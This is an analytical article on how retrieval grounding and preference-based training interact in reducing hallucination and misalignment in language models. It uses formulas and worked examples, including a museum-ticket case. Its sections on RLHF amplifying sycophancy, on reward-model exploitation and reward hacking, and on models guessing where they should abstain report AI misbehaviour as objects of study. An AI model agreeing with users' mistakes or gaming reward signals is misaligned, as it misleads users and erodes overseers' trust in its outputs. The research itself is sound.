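# Whether retrieval grounding and preference-based training reduce hallucination and misalignment independently or jointly

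## What the two interventions change and what "independently" means

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, a fragment of a word at a time. It usually answers questions fluently, whether or not its training has equipped it to answer them well. Most work on fixing these models has focused on two kinds of failure. The first is hallucination, in which the model states things that are false or unsupported by the text it has been given. The second is misalignment, in which the model behaves in ways its developers did not want, for instance by helping with a burglary or agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong.

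Developers typically use retrieval grounding to reduce hallucination and preference-based training to reduce misalignment. Retrieval grounding, better known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Preference-based training adjusts the model itself, using judgements about which of two or more answers is better. ChatGPT, Gemini and their rivals have had both, so an accurate and courteous answer from one of them doesn't show which method was responsible. Whether the two work separately, help each other or interfere with each other is a causal question, and answering it requires a clear definition of "independently".

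### Retrieval: what the model reads

Suppose someone asks an assistant how much a ticket to the city museum costs. The model's training text may have contained an old price, several conflicting prices or none. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes retrieval as a seven-stage pipeline, and the museum question can illustrate its main steps.

Software first builds a searchable index of short passages. When a question comes in, the system turns it into one or more search queries. It may reword the question, split it into parts, add related terms, or have a model write a hypothetical answer and search for similar text. The search retrieves candidate passages from the index, and a re-ranking step moves the most useful ones to the top. The system then removes duplicates, favours recent sources, and labels the remaining passages with their source and date. The model receives the question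 and these passages, with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.

Each of these steps can be done in different ways. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish search by keyword from search by meaning. Keyword search is fast and easy to inspect but misses paraphrases. Search by meaning converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Combining the two often works better than using either alone. The retrieved text can be added to the model's input, fed into its intermediate layers, or used at the output to shift the probabilities of the next word. Adding it to the input remains the most common method because it is simple and works with existing models.

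In that ordinary arrangement, retrieval leaves the model's parameters (the billions of numbers learned in training) unchanged, so removing the passages restores the original model's behavior. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) describes exceptions such as REALM, which build retrieval into training itself. For those systems, the line between retrieval and training is less clear.

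The passages also do not erase what the model learned earlier. The museum's page may give ten euros while most of the training text gave eight. Which figure the model gives depends on how it tends to handle such conflicts, and training changes that tendency.

### Preference-based training: how the model responds

The classic method of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its standard form to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. Human labellers then mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Some labellers also rate how much better it is, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a simple choice between the two before using it.

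From many such choices the developers train a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, the score r. The scores have to account for the labellers' choices through a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the actual choices as well as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every answer would leave the probabilities unchanged.

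Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases its scores without restraint will drift towards text that exploits the imperfections. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximise

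average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, appeared in 2023 and pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The shortcut is algebraic. For any given reward, the model that maximises the quantity above gives each answer y a probability proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where p₀(y) is the probability under the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

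r(y) = β × log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the question

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so the unknown term cancels. Developers can put the remaining expression into the formula for the labellers' choices and train the language model directly on the pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly.

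Both routes change the model's parameters, so their effects persist in every later conversation, with or without documents. Retrieval changes the model's input, while preference-based training changes how it responds. Lambert describes the dominant effect of this training as a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, and counts safety among the early successes. Since preference-based training can also change how the model responds to retrieved documents, the two interventions can interact.

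### Preference rewards and correctness rewards

Lambert points out that the answer a labeller prefers is often just better than the alternative shown (clearer, safer, less incorrect), and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Preference-based training therefore rewards truth only as far as labellers notice it and care about it. According to *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark study, RLHF can reduce hallucination when annotators penalise false or unsupported claims, and can increase it when the model learns to agree with mistaken premises because doing so appears helpful.

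A correctness reward depends on checking the answer against a reference or sources, not on whether anyone likes it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one, and 0 for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better only when p is above one half. Under a two-valued scheme that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, a guess can never score worse than an admission of ignorance, so training pushes the model to guess every time.

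Moving the middle value moves the break-even point. If abstaining costs half a point, answering pays whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%; if abstaining earns half a point, the bar rises to 75%. Wei and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model under all three settings and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages attached. The model's behaviour moved in the direction the arithmetic suggests:

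| Reward for abstaining | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Several of the most informative experiments on truthfulness use correctness rewards, so their results do not necessarily apply to training on human preferences. The same algorithm can use either kind of reward, so its name does not identify which one was used. Wei and colleagues also ran DPO, for example, but they built the pairs from correctness. Each pair ranked a right answer above a wrong one or, where the model had failed a question in all 256 attempts, "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

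Retrieval can also be part of the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards the model only if its output passes a check against retrieved evidence. This method uses the documents to grade the answer rather than to inform it, so "retrieval" in a description of an experiment may refer to either use.

### Kinds of error

In the museum example, a ticket now costs ten euros. A model that answers "eight" has made a factual error, because the answer is false whatever any document contains. An unsupported claim is one that the supplied documents do not back, whether or not it is true. If the retrieved pages give only the opening hours and the model answers "ten" from memory, the answer is true but unsupported.

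The opposite case is a bigger problem for retrieval. The search may turn up a page from before the price rise, and the model may copy "eight" from it accurately. The answer is then faithful to its source but false, so it will pass a test that compares answers with documents and fail one that compares them with the facts.

Wei and colleagues give a real example of a correct answer with weak support. The question was how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The retrieved documents mentioned a nomination for that award and four Grammy wins, but didn't link any of the wins to that category. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the answer must be zero because no document recorded a win. Zero is correct, and the automatic judge gave it full marks, but the absence of a recorded win in a handful of web pages is weak evidence for it.

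Published definitions of hallucination don't match these distinctions. Gumaan calls an output intrinsically hallucinated if it contradicts the source, and extrinsically hallucinated if it adds something that neither the source nor any accessible reference can verify. Li and colleagues include conflicts with the user's instructions as well as with the facts. Wei and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that are factually incorrect. So a rate of 20% in one study and 15% in another may not measure the same thing.

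Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know what a ticket costs." Refusing to explain how to disable the museum's alarm is a separate behaviour, because the model may well know how. Abstention complicates any error rate, because a system can make fewer errors by answering less often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based check, the hallucination rate fell to 3.6%, but the trained model abstained on the vast majority of questions, and its scores imply that it answered almost none correctly.

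Misalignment here means behaviour the developers did not want, such as explaining how to disable the alarm or agreeing with a visitor who wrongly insists that admission is free. The second example, sycophancy, is also a factual error, so a single answer of this kind counts as both hallucination and misalignment.

### The usual division of labour

The common account is that retrieval reduces hallucination and preference-based training reduces misalignment. This makes some sense, since a document can supply a price that the model never learned, but a page about the museum does nothing to discourage help with a burglary. The literature does not follow this division strictly, though. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists both retrieval and alignment after pretraining as ways to mitigate hallucination, and Gumaan credits RLHF with reducing blatant false statements in InstructGPT and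 related models.

Surveys also tend to present mitigation methods as complementary. Gumaan writes that many of them "can be combined for better results". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) concludes that no single approach can address every failure mode, and recommends pipelines that combine retrieval, control of the model's reasoning and changes to the model itself. This is reasonable advice for engineers but weak evidence about joint effects, because Gumaan offers no experiment to support the remark and the other survey argues from the limitations of the individual methods.

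Li and colleagues object that earlier surveys treated mitigation methods as relatively independent and paid limited attention to their interactions. But they examine only the interactions between retrieval and reasoning and place reinforcement learning outside their focus, so they don't address the pairing of retrieval with preference-based training either.

### Independent, reinforcing, cancelling

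To test that pairing, an experimenter needs a two-by-two design, in which the same questions go to four versions of one system: with neither intervention, with retrieval only, with preference-based training only, and with both. The invented error rates below show three ways such an experiment might come out. Only the combined system's error rate differs from column to column.

| Version of the system | Independent | Reinforcing | Cancelling |
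|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Retrieval only | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Preference-based training only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 14% | 8% | 22% |
| Interaction, in percentage points | 0 | −6 | +8 |

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one intervention changes when the other is present. In symbols,

interaction = both − retrieval only − training only + neither

Without documents, training lowers the error rate by ten points, from 40% to 30%. With documents, it lowers the rate by the same ten points in the independent column, from 24% to 14%, but by sixteen points in the reinforcing column and only two in the cancelling column. Comparing the effects of retrieval gives the same interaction. In the cancelling column, retrieval lowers the error rate by sixteen points for the untrained model and eight for the trained one, and this difference of eight points matches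 the difference between training's effects with and without documents. Because the outcome is an error rate, a negative interaction means that the two interventions together reduce errors by more than the sum of their separate effects. These classifications apply to effects measured in percentage points, and comparing ratios can classify the same four error rates differently.

Two interventions can be "cancelling" and still reduce errors when combined. At 22%, the combined system makes fewer errors than any other version in its column. Adding training to a system with retrieval would increase errors only if the combined rate rose above 24%.

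Researchers need to test all four versions to tell the columns apart. A team that tests only "neither" against "both" will see a drop from 40% to 14%, 8% or 22%, and in each case could claim that the two methods work well together.

Two interventions can also address different failure modes without their effects adding up. Suppose retrieval remedies missing knowledge and training remedies compliance with harmful requests, but the training also leaves the model inclined to side with the user whenever the user and a document disagree. Retrieval then helps less than it did before the training, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

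Suppose both interventions reduce errors caused by missing knowledge. The untreated model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Retrieval supplies the right answer to 16 of those, and training makes the model abstain on 10. If the 16 and the 10 are different questions, 14 errors remain and the effects add exactly, even though both interventions address the same failure mode. If all 10 are among the 16, 24 errors remain and training contributes nothing beyond retrieval.

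In its strict form, the usual division of labour holds that retrieval has no effect on misalignment and preference-based training has no effect on factual errors. An experiment might confirm both claims for each intervention on its own and still find an interaction, because training can change how well a model uses documents without changing how well it answers without them. Each outcome also needs to be measured separately under all four conditions (neither intervention, each alone, and both together), because the effects of the two interventions could add up on factual errors but interfere with each other on harmful requests.

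## What theory predicts when the two are combined

RLHF has an exact solution on paper, and adding documents to that solution yields a first prediction about joint effects. The objective is the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model p₀, usually called the reference model. For a question x, the model that maximises it gives each answer y the probability

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

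where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on this formula. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each answer. The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so there is no other maximum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. If answer A earns one more point of reward than answer B, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

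### Adding documents to the formula

The derivation works for any input, so the input can be a question x together with retrieved documents D. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B removes Z, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [p*(A | x, D) / p*(B | x, D)] = log [p₀(A | x, D) / p₀(B | x, D)] + [r(x, D, A) − r(x, D, B)] / β

The first term on the right is the log-odds of the untrained model when it has the documents, so it contains everything retrieval does on its own. The second term is the contribution of training. Write g(D) for the reward gap between A and B when the documents are present, and g(∅) for the gap when they are absent. Comparing the four versions of the system then gives

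interaction in log-odds = [g(D) − g(∅)] / β

If the gap is the same with and without documents, the interaction is zero and the two effects add. In the museum example, suppose the untrained model's odds of answering "ten euros" rather than "eight" are 1:4. The museum's page multiplies those odds by 12, to 3:1. If training doubles the odds to 1:2 without the page, it also doubles them to 6:1 with the page.

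The condition is a little weaker than it looks, because Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards lead to the same optimum if they differ only by an amount that depends on the input and not on the answer. The effects would therefore still add if labellers raised every answer's mark by the same amount when sources accompany it. A change in marks matters only if it alters the gap between answers.

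A correctness reward meets the condition by definition. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the same formula with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so the gap between right and wrong answers is one point whatever the documents contain. Human preferences may not meet it, because a labeller who can see the museum's page may judge the two prices differently from one who can't.

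An experiment on a related problem gives some support for adding the two effects on the log-odds scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers matched a persona, such as a narcissist, and also steered the model's internal activations towards that persona. In their formula, the log-odds of a persona-matching answer equal a starting value, which steering shifts, plus the evidence from the examples. The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. But steering does not change the model's parameters, as preference-based training does, and the examples demonstrated a behaviour, whereas retrieved documents would supply facts. The result therefore makes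 additivity plausible for retrieval and preference-based training but does not test it.

### What breaks the sum

Rewards for supported claims are the most obvious problem. Suppose a museum ticket costs ten, but labellers without sources can't tell whether "ten" or "eight" is right, so both answers earn the same reward on average. When labellers have the museum's page, the answer it supports earns 1.1 points more. With β = 1, training then triples the odds of "ten" over "eight" when the page is present and leaves them unchanged when it is absent, so the two interventions reinforce each other. If the page dates from before the price rise, the same reward triples the odds of "eight", and training makes the model more likely to repeat the outdated price. A smaller β magnifies both effects. At β = 0.1, a change of only 0.1 points in the reward gap changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

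It also matters where the documents enter the formula. Fan extends the optimum to inputs with context, in this case sets of worked examples, by letting the reward depend on the context but leaving it out of the reference model. This choice would suit retrieval poorly, because even before preference training, a model's answers plainly change when it has a relevant page to read.

The sum can also fail because optimisation is incomplete. Practical RLHF algorithms such as PPO only approximate the optimum, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which training resets the reference model to the current model at intervals. In theory, k rounds of this with a given β have the same optimum as a single round with β/k. In experiments, the two procedures reached equivalent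 scores on the reward model, but the true reward, which the reward model only estimates, was significantly higher with the resets. The optimum alone therefore doesn't determine how a trained model behaves. If training gets closer to its optimum on bare questions than on questions with long documents attached, an interaction appears even when the reward gap is constant.

The formula also treats every input as a separate problem with its own reward. In practice, the network trains on a limited set of prompts and generalises to the rest. If none of those prompts contained retrieved text, training did not determine the second term for inputs that do. The learned preference might carry over in full, in part or not at all. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, but it does not protect against unfamiliar inputs.

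Finally, multiplying the odds of a very unlikely answer adds little to its probability. Fan assumes that the reference model gives some probability to any answer the trained model might produce. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance meets that assumption, but tripling its odds raises the chance only to about three in a million. If a document first raises the answer's chance to 50%, the same tripling takes it to 75%.

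### The choice of scale

Effects that add in log-odds generally do not add in percentage points. Take a question on which the model errs half the time, so the odds of an error are 1 to 1. Suppose retrieval and training each cut those odds to a third, so that either one alone lowers the error rate to 25%. If their effects add in log-odds, the two together cut the odds to a ninth, and the error rate falls to 10%. Adding percentage points would predict 0%, since each intervention alone removes 25 points. The table repeats the calculation for other starting error rates.

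| Error rate with neither | With either one alone | With both | Prediction from adding points | Interaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 50% | 60% | −10 |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% | +10 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 1.2% | −2.9% | +4.1 |

Neither intervention changes how the other works in any row. But an analyst who measures effects in percentage points would say that they reinforce each other on the hard question and cancel on the other two, where adding the two reductions eventually gives an impossible negative error rate. This kind of cancelling is a floor effect, because each intervention leaves fewer errors for the other to remove.

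Averaging over questions can mislead on either scale. Suppose half the questions in a test start at a 90% error rate and half at 10%, for an average of 50%, and each intervention cuts the odds of error on every question to a third. Either intervention alone brings the average to 39.3%, and both together bring it to 25.6%. Converting the averages to odds and multiplying would predict 29.5%. The exact sum holds for two answers to the same question but not for averages across questions, so a pooled hallucination rate can show an interaction that no individual question has.

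### Why models guess

The log-odds formula is least realistic for facts that the model never learned. With a correctness reward, the formula predicts higher odds of the right answer on every question, because the reward contains that answer. On a new question, the trained model has no reward to draw on and must rely on what it has learned and what retrieval supplies, though training can still change whether it answers at all.

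Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that current practice pushes that decision the wrong way. They begin with pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to continue text. A pretrained model can be used to test whether a statement is valid, by accepting the statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability and rejecting it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the error rate of this test, minus correction terms that are usually small. Errors are therefore likely wherever valid statements are hard to tell from invalid ones, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20%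 of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the best guess then always has a higher expected score than abstaining, as it does under a two-valued training reward. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers choose models and methods partly by such scores, so over time they select for guessing.

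Retrieval gives a model fewer occasions to guess but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. The proof makes no assumption about how a model arrives at its answer, and Kalai and colleagues point out that it also covers models with retrieval. When the search doesn't yield a confident answer, guessing still scores better than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work in *Nature*, adds that some questions will remain unanswerable even with better search, such as birthdays that nobody has listed.

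They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns none, and an error loses L points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

The *Nature* version includes a test of four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more often as the stakes rose, but Kalai and colleagues found that, at the equivalent of penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

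The argument is about test scores. It extends to preference-based training only if labellers prefer a plausible guess to "I don't know". Labellers who penalise falsehoods discourage guessing, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and DPO reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model outputs.

### Training as a threshold for answering

The same arithmetic suggests a second way to model the joint effect. Retrieval changes the chance that the model's best answer is right, while training changes the confidence threshold the model must reach before it answers. The ternary reward that Wei and colleagues used can move that threshold, and labellers' attitudes to guessing could also move it.

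In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model without retrieval has a 0.9 chance of being right on 40 and a 0.3 chance on the other 60. Retrieval finds useful passages for 30 of the hard questions, so the model now has a 0.9 chance on 70 questions and a 0.3 chance on 30. Without preference-based training, the model answers every question and makes an average of 4 + 42 = 46 errors without retrieval and 7 + 21 = 28 with it. Preference-based training then sets the threshold for answering at 0.5, so the model abstains on every question where its chance is 0.3.

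| Version of the system | Errors | Correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| Retrieval only | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Threshold only | 4 | 36 | 60 |
| Both | 7 | 63 | 30 |

Retrieval helps the trained model more than the untrained one, adding 27 correct answers (from 36 to 63) compared with 18. The interaction in errors still counts as cancelling, at 7 − 28 − 4 + 46 = +21, because retrieval removes 18 errors from the untrained model and adds 3 to the trained one. The 3 extra errors come from 30 questions that the trained model skips without retrieval but answers with 90% accuracy with it. Its error rate on the questions it answers is 10% with or without retrieval.

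So the same four systems show cancelling effects on errors and reinforcing effects on correct answers. A combined score doesn't settle which description is right, because the result depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If errors carry no penalty, the interaction in the score is +9, so the combination improves the score by more than the two separate gains added together. If an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, the scores are 8 with neither, 44 with retrieval, 32 with the threshold and 56 with both. The combination still scores highest, but below the 68 that adding the separate gains would give.

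These predictions assume that the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose a search on the 30 remaining hard questions returns passages that are on topic but lack the answer. The chance of being right stays at 0.3, but the model's confidence rises to 0.7, perhaps because the passages contain plausible names and dates. The trained model now answers all 100 questions, getting 72 right and 28 wrong. Retrieval alone gives the same result, so the threshold no longer provides any benefit. Compared with the trained model without retrieval, errors rise from 4 to 28. In some experiments, models abstained less often when given documents, so this could happen in practice.

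If only some of the hard questions cross the threshold, the damage is partial, and every ten that cross add seven errors and three correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would restore the original result in the example, because confidence on the hard questions is only 0.7. If the passages lifted it to 0.9, the system would be as confident on the hard questions as on the easy ones, and no threshold could separate them. For a threshold to work, confidence after retrieval must remain higher on questions the system can answer than on those it can't.

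Training can also make a language model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The threshold model assumes that training leaves the language model's knowledge and calibration intact, and that the same threshold applies with and without documents. It also leaves out the user, who may have strong views about the answer.

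### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, return to the RLHF optimum and ask when it makes a model more likely to agree with a mistaken user. Take the museum visitor who insists that admission is free. Divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the visitor, and let a be the reference model's probability of agreeing. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing replies, and M₀ the average over its corrections. After training,

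odds of agreeing = a/(1 − a) × M₁/M₀

Training therefore increases sycophancy on a given question exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. When training is weak (a large β), this condition reduces to agreeing replies having a higher average reward than corrections. When training is strong (a small β), the exponential gives the highest rewards most of the weight, so a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have a higher average reward.

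The reward gap comes from labellers' preferences. Shapira and colleagues consider every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correction, convert the share of labellers who prefer the agreeing reply into log-odds, and take the average. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labellers' choices accurately, this average equals the mean reward gap. The average can be negative even when a majority prefers agreement in most pairings. Suppose labellers compare one agreeing reply with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing reply to nine of the corrections by 55% to 45%, but prefer the tenth correction, which is excellent, by 95% to 5%. The first nine pairings contribute about 0.2 each and the tenth about −2.9, so the average is negative and the learned reward is higher for corrections on average.

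Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They added a user's wrong suggestion to each of a set of factual questions, then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the predicted direction, although choosing among finished replies is a milder intervention than retraining the model.

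The prompts contained no retrieved documents, but the formula suggests how documents could change the result. The museum's page should make the untrained model less likely to agree that admission is free. Suppose it cuts a from 40% to 5%, and that training doubles the odds of agreeing in either case. Training then raises sycophancy from 40% to 57% without the page, and from 5% to about 9.5% with it. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about a model's own knowledge, arguing that training has little to amplify where the reference model is already confident whatever the user believes. A page that supports the visitor's mistake would raise a, and the trained model would agree even more often.

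Changing a alters how much sycophancy training adds, but only a change in M₁/M₀ can turn an increase into a decrease. Documents could change that ratio if labellers see the page during training and come to prefer the correction it supports. They could also change it while the reward for each individual reply stays fixed. With the page available, the untrained model might replace a vague correction with one that quotes the price, and if labellers like that kind of correction better, M₀ rises. Constant reward gaps between individual answers therefore guarantee that the effects of documents and training add exactly when comparing those answers, but not when comparing groups of answers. This problem doesn't arise with correctness rewards, since every right answer earns the same reward.

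Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches its optimum exactly, and acknowledge that deployed systems have neither. Even under those assumptions, a document gives only limited protection. If strong optimisation makes M₁ a thousand times M₀, a model that agreed with the visitor only 5% of the time when given the correct price would then agree 98% of the time.

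## Experiments that change only retrieval

The simplest way to measure the effect of retrieved documents is to keep a model's parameters fixed, ask it the same questions with and without the documents, and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The threshold model in the previous section shows why abstentions need their own count.

### Sufficient context

When a model given retrieved documents answers incorrectly, either the search missed the necessary information or the model failed to use it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these cases. A question has sufficient context if the documents support some plausible answer to it, and insufficient context if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in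 Texas. If the documents add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

Context can be sufficient even if the plausible answer it supports is false. A museum page with an outdated price, for example, is sufficient context for a question about the ticket price. A rater can therefore judge documents without knowing the right answer, but sufficient context can also lead a model to a false answer.

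Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult cases by hand and compared several automatic raters with those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, was right in 93% of cases. A simpler test, which checked whether the documents contained the known answer, was right in 81%. They ran the Gemini rater on three question sets. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages, and 77.4% of its cases had sufficient context. The share was about 45% for Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts. It was about 44% for HotpotQA, for which they retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question.

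Adding documents raised the share of correct answers and lowered abstention. Among three models from mid-2024, abstention fell from 84.1% to 52% of questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues take these drops as a sign that documents weaken a model's ability to abstain when it should, but the figures alone don't establish this, because a model given the answer ought to stop abstaining. The 115 hand-labelled cases are more informative because they show what the models did when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

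| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

When the context was insufficient, the models abstained at least half the time, but two of them gave wrong answers in more than a third of cases. Only 52 cases had insufficient context, so each one changes these rates by about two percentage points.

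Models also make errors when the context is sufficient, so better search can't remove all errors. Sometimes the source contradicts the benchmark's reference answer, and the model is marked wrong for following its source. In other cases, the context contains all the necessary facts but the model combines them incorrectly, typically when the question requires several steps or arithmetic. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause in a substantial number of cases.

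Making the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the three larger question sets, the leading models answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly, for example by guessing between two options or filling a gap from memory. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small separate predictor to decide when to answer, using the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%.

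They also tried to teach abstention directly, by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. One version learned from the reference answers. In two others, "I don't know" replaced the answer in 20% of the examples, chosen either at random or from those with insufficient context. The results on Musique were:

| Version of Mistral 7B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
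| Original, no documents | 6.6% | 63.6% | 29.8% |
| Original, with documents | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |
| Fine-tuned on reference answers, with documents | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0% |
| 20% "I don't know" at random, with documents | 23.0% | 75.8% | 1.2% |
| 20% "I don't know" for insufficient context, with documents | 23.0% | 74.8% | 2.2% |

Every fine-tuned version made more errors than the original model with documents, and the "I don't know" examples barely restored abstention. These results are weak evidence against training for abstention in general, because training was unstable and Joren and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which favours models that guess.

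The first two rows show that a single score can be misleading. With documents, the model's correct answers on Musique rose by 22 points, but its errors fell by only four because abstentions fell by 18. On HotpotQA, the same model's correct answers rose by about 15 points and its errors fell by 16, with abstentions almost unchanged.

### When documents raise or lower abstention

Later experiments find a smaller fall in abstention, and sometimes a rise. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", had no proper answer. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of appropriate abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model,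 Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rate for the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

The content of the search results mattered more than whether the model searched. The six models in this comparison abstained on fewer than 20% of the unanswerable questions when the retrieved documents pointed only towards an answer, and on about 90% or more when the documents contained only signs that the question had no answer. These two groups contain different questions, though, so some of the gap may come from the questions.

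*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) removed that problem by editing the pages. It asked models which disease a drug treats or should not be used for, and offered "Not enough information to tell" as an option. Some pages named the exact disease, some named only its broader family, and some named neither. For three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a page that named neither raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no page. A page that named only the family raised abstention by 13.8 points less than a page that named neither, and about half of the extra answers the models gave were wrong.

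They then took 130 pages that named the disease and made two versions of each. One version replaced the disease's name with the name of its disease family, and the other removed the sentences that mentioned the disease. The abstention rate was 17.4 points lower with the family's name than with the sentences removed, although the question and options were the same. A partial clue therefore causes these models to answer more often. This resembles the case in the threshold model where a passage raises confidence more than it raises the chance of being right.

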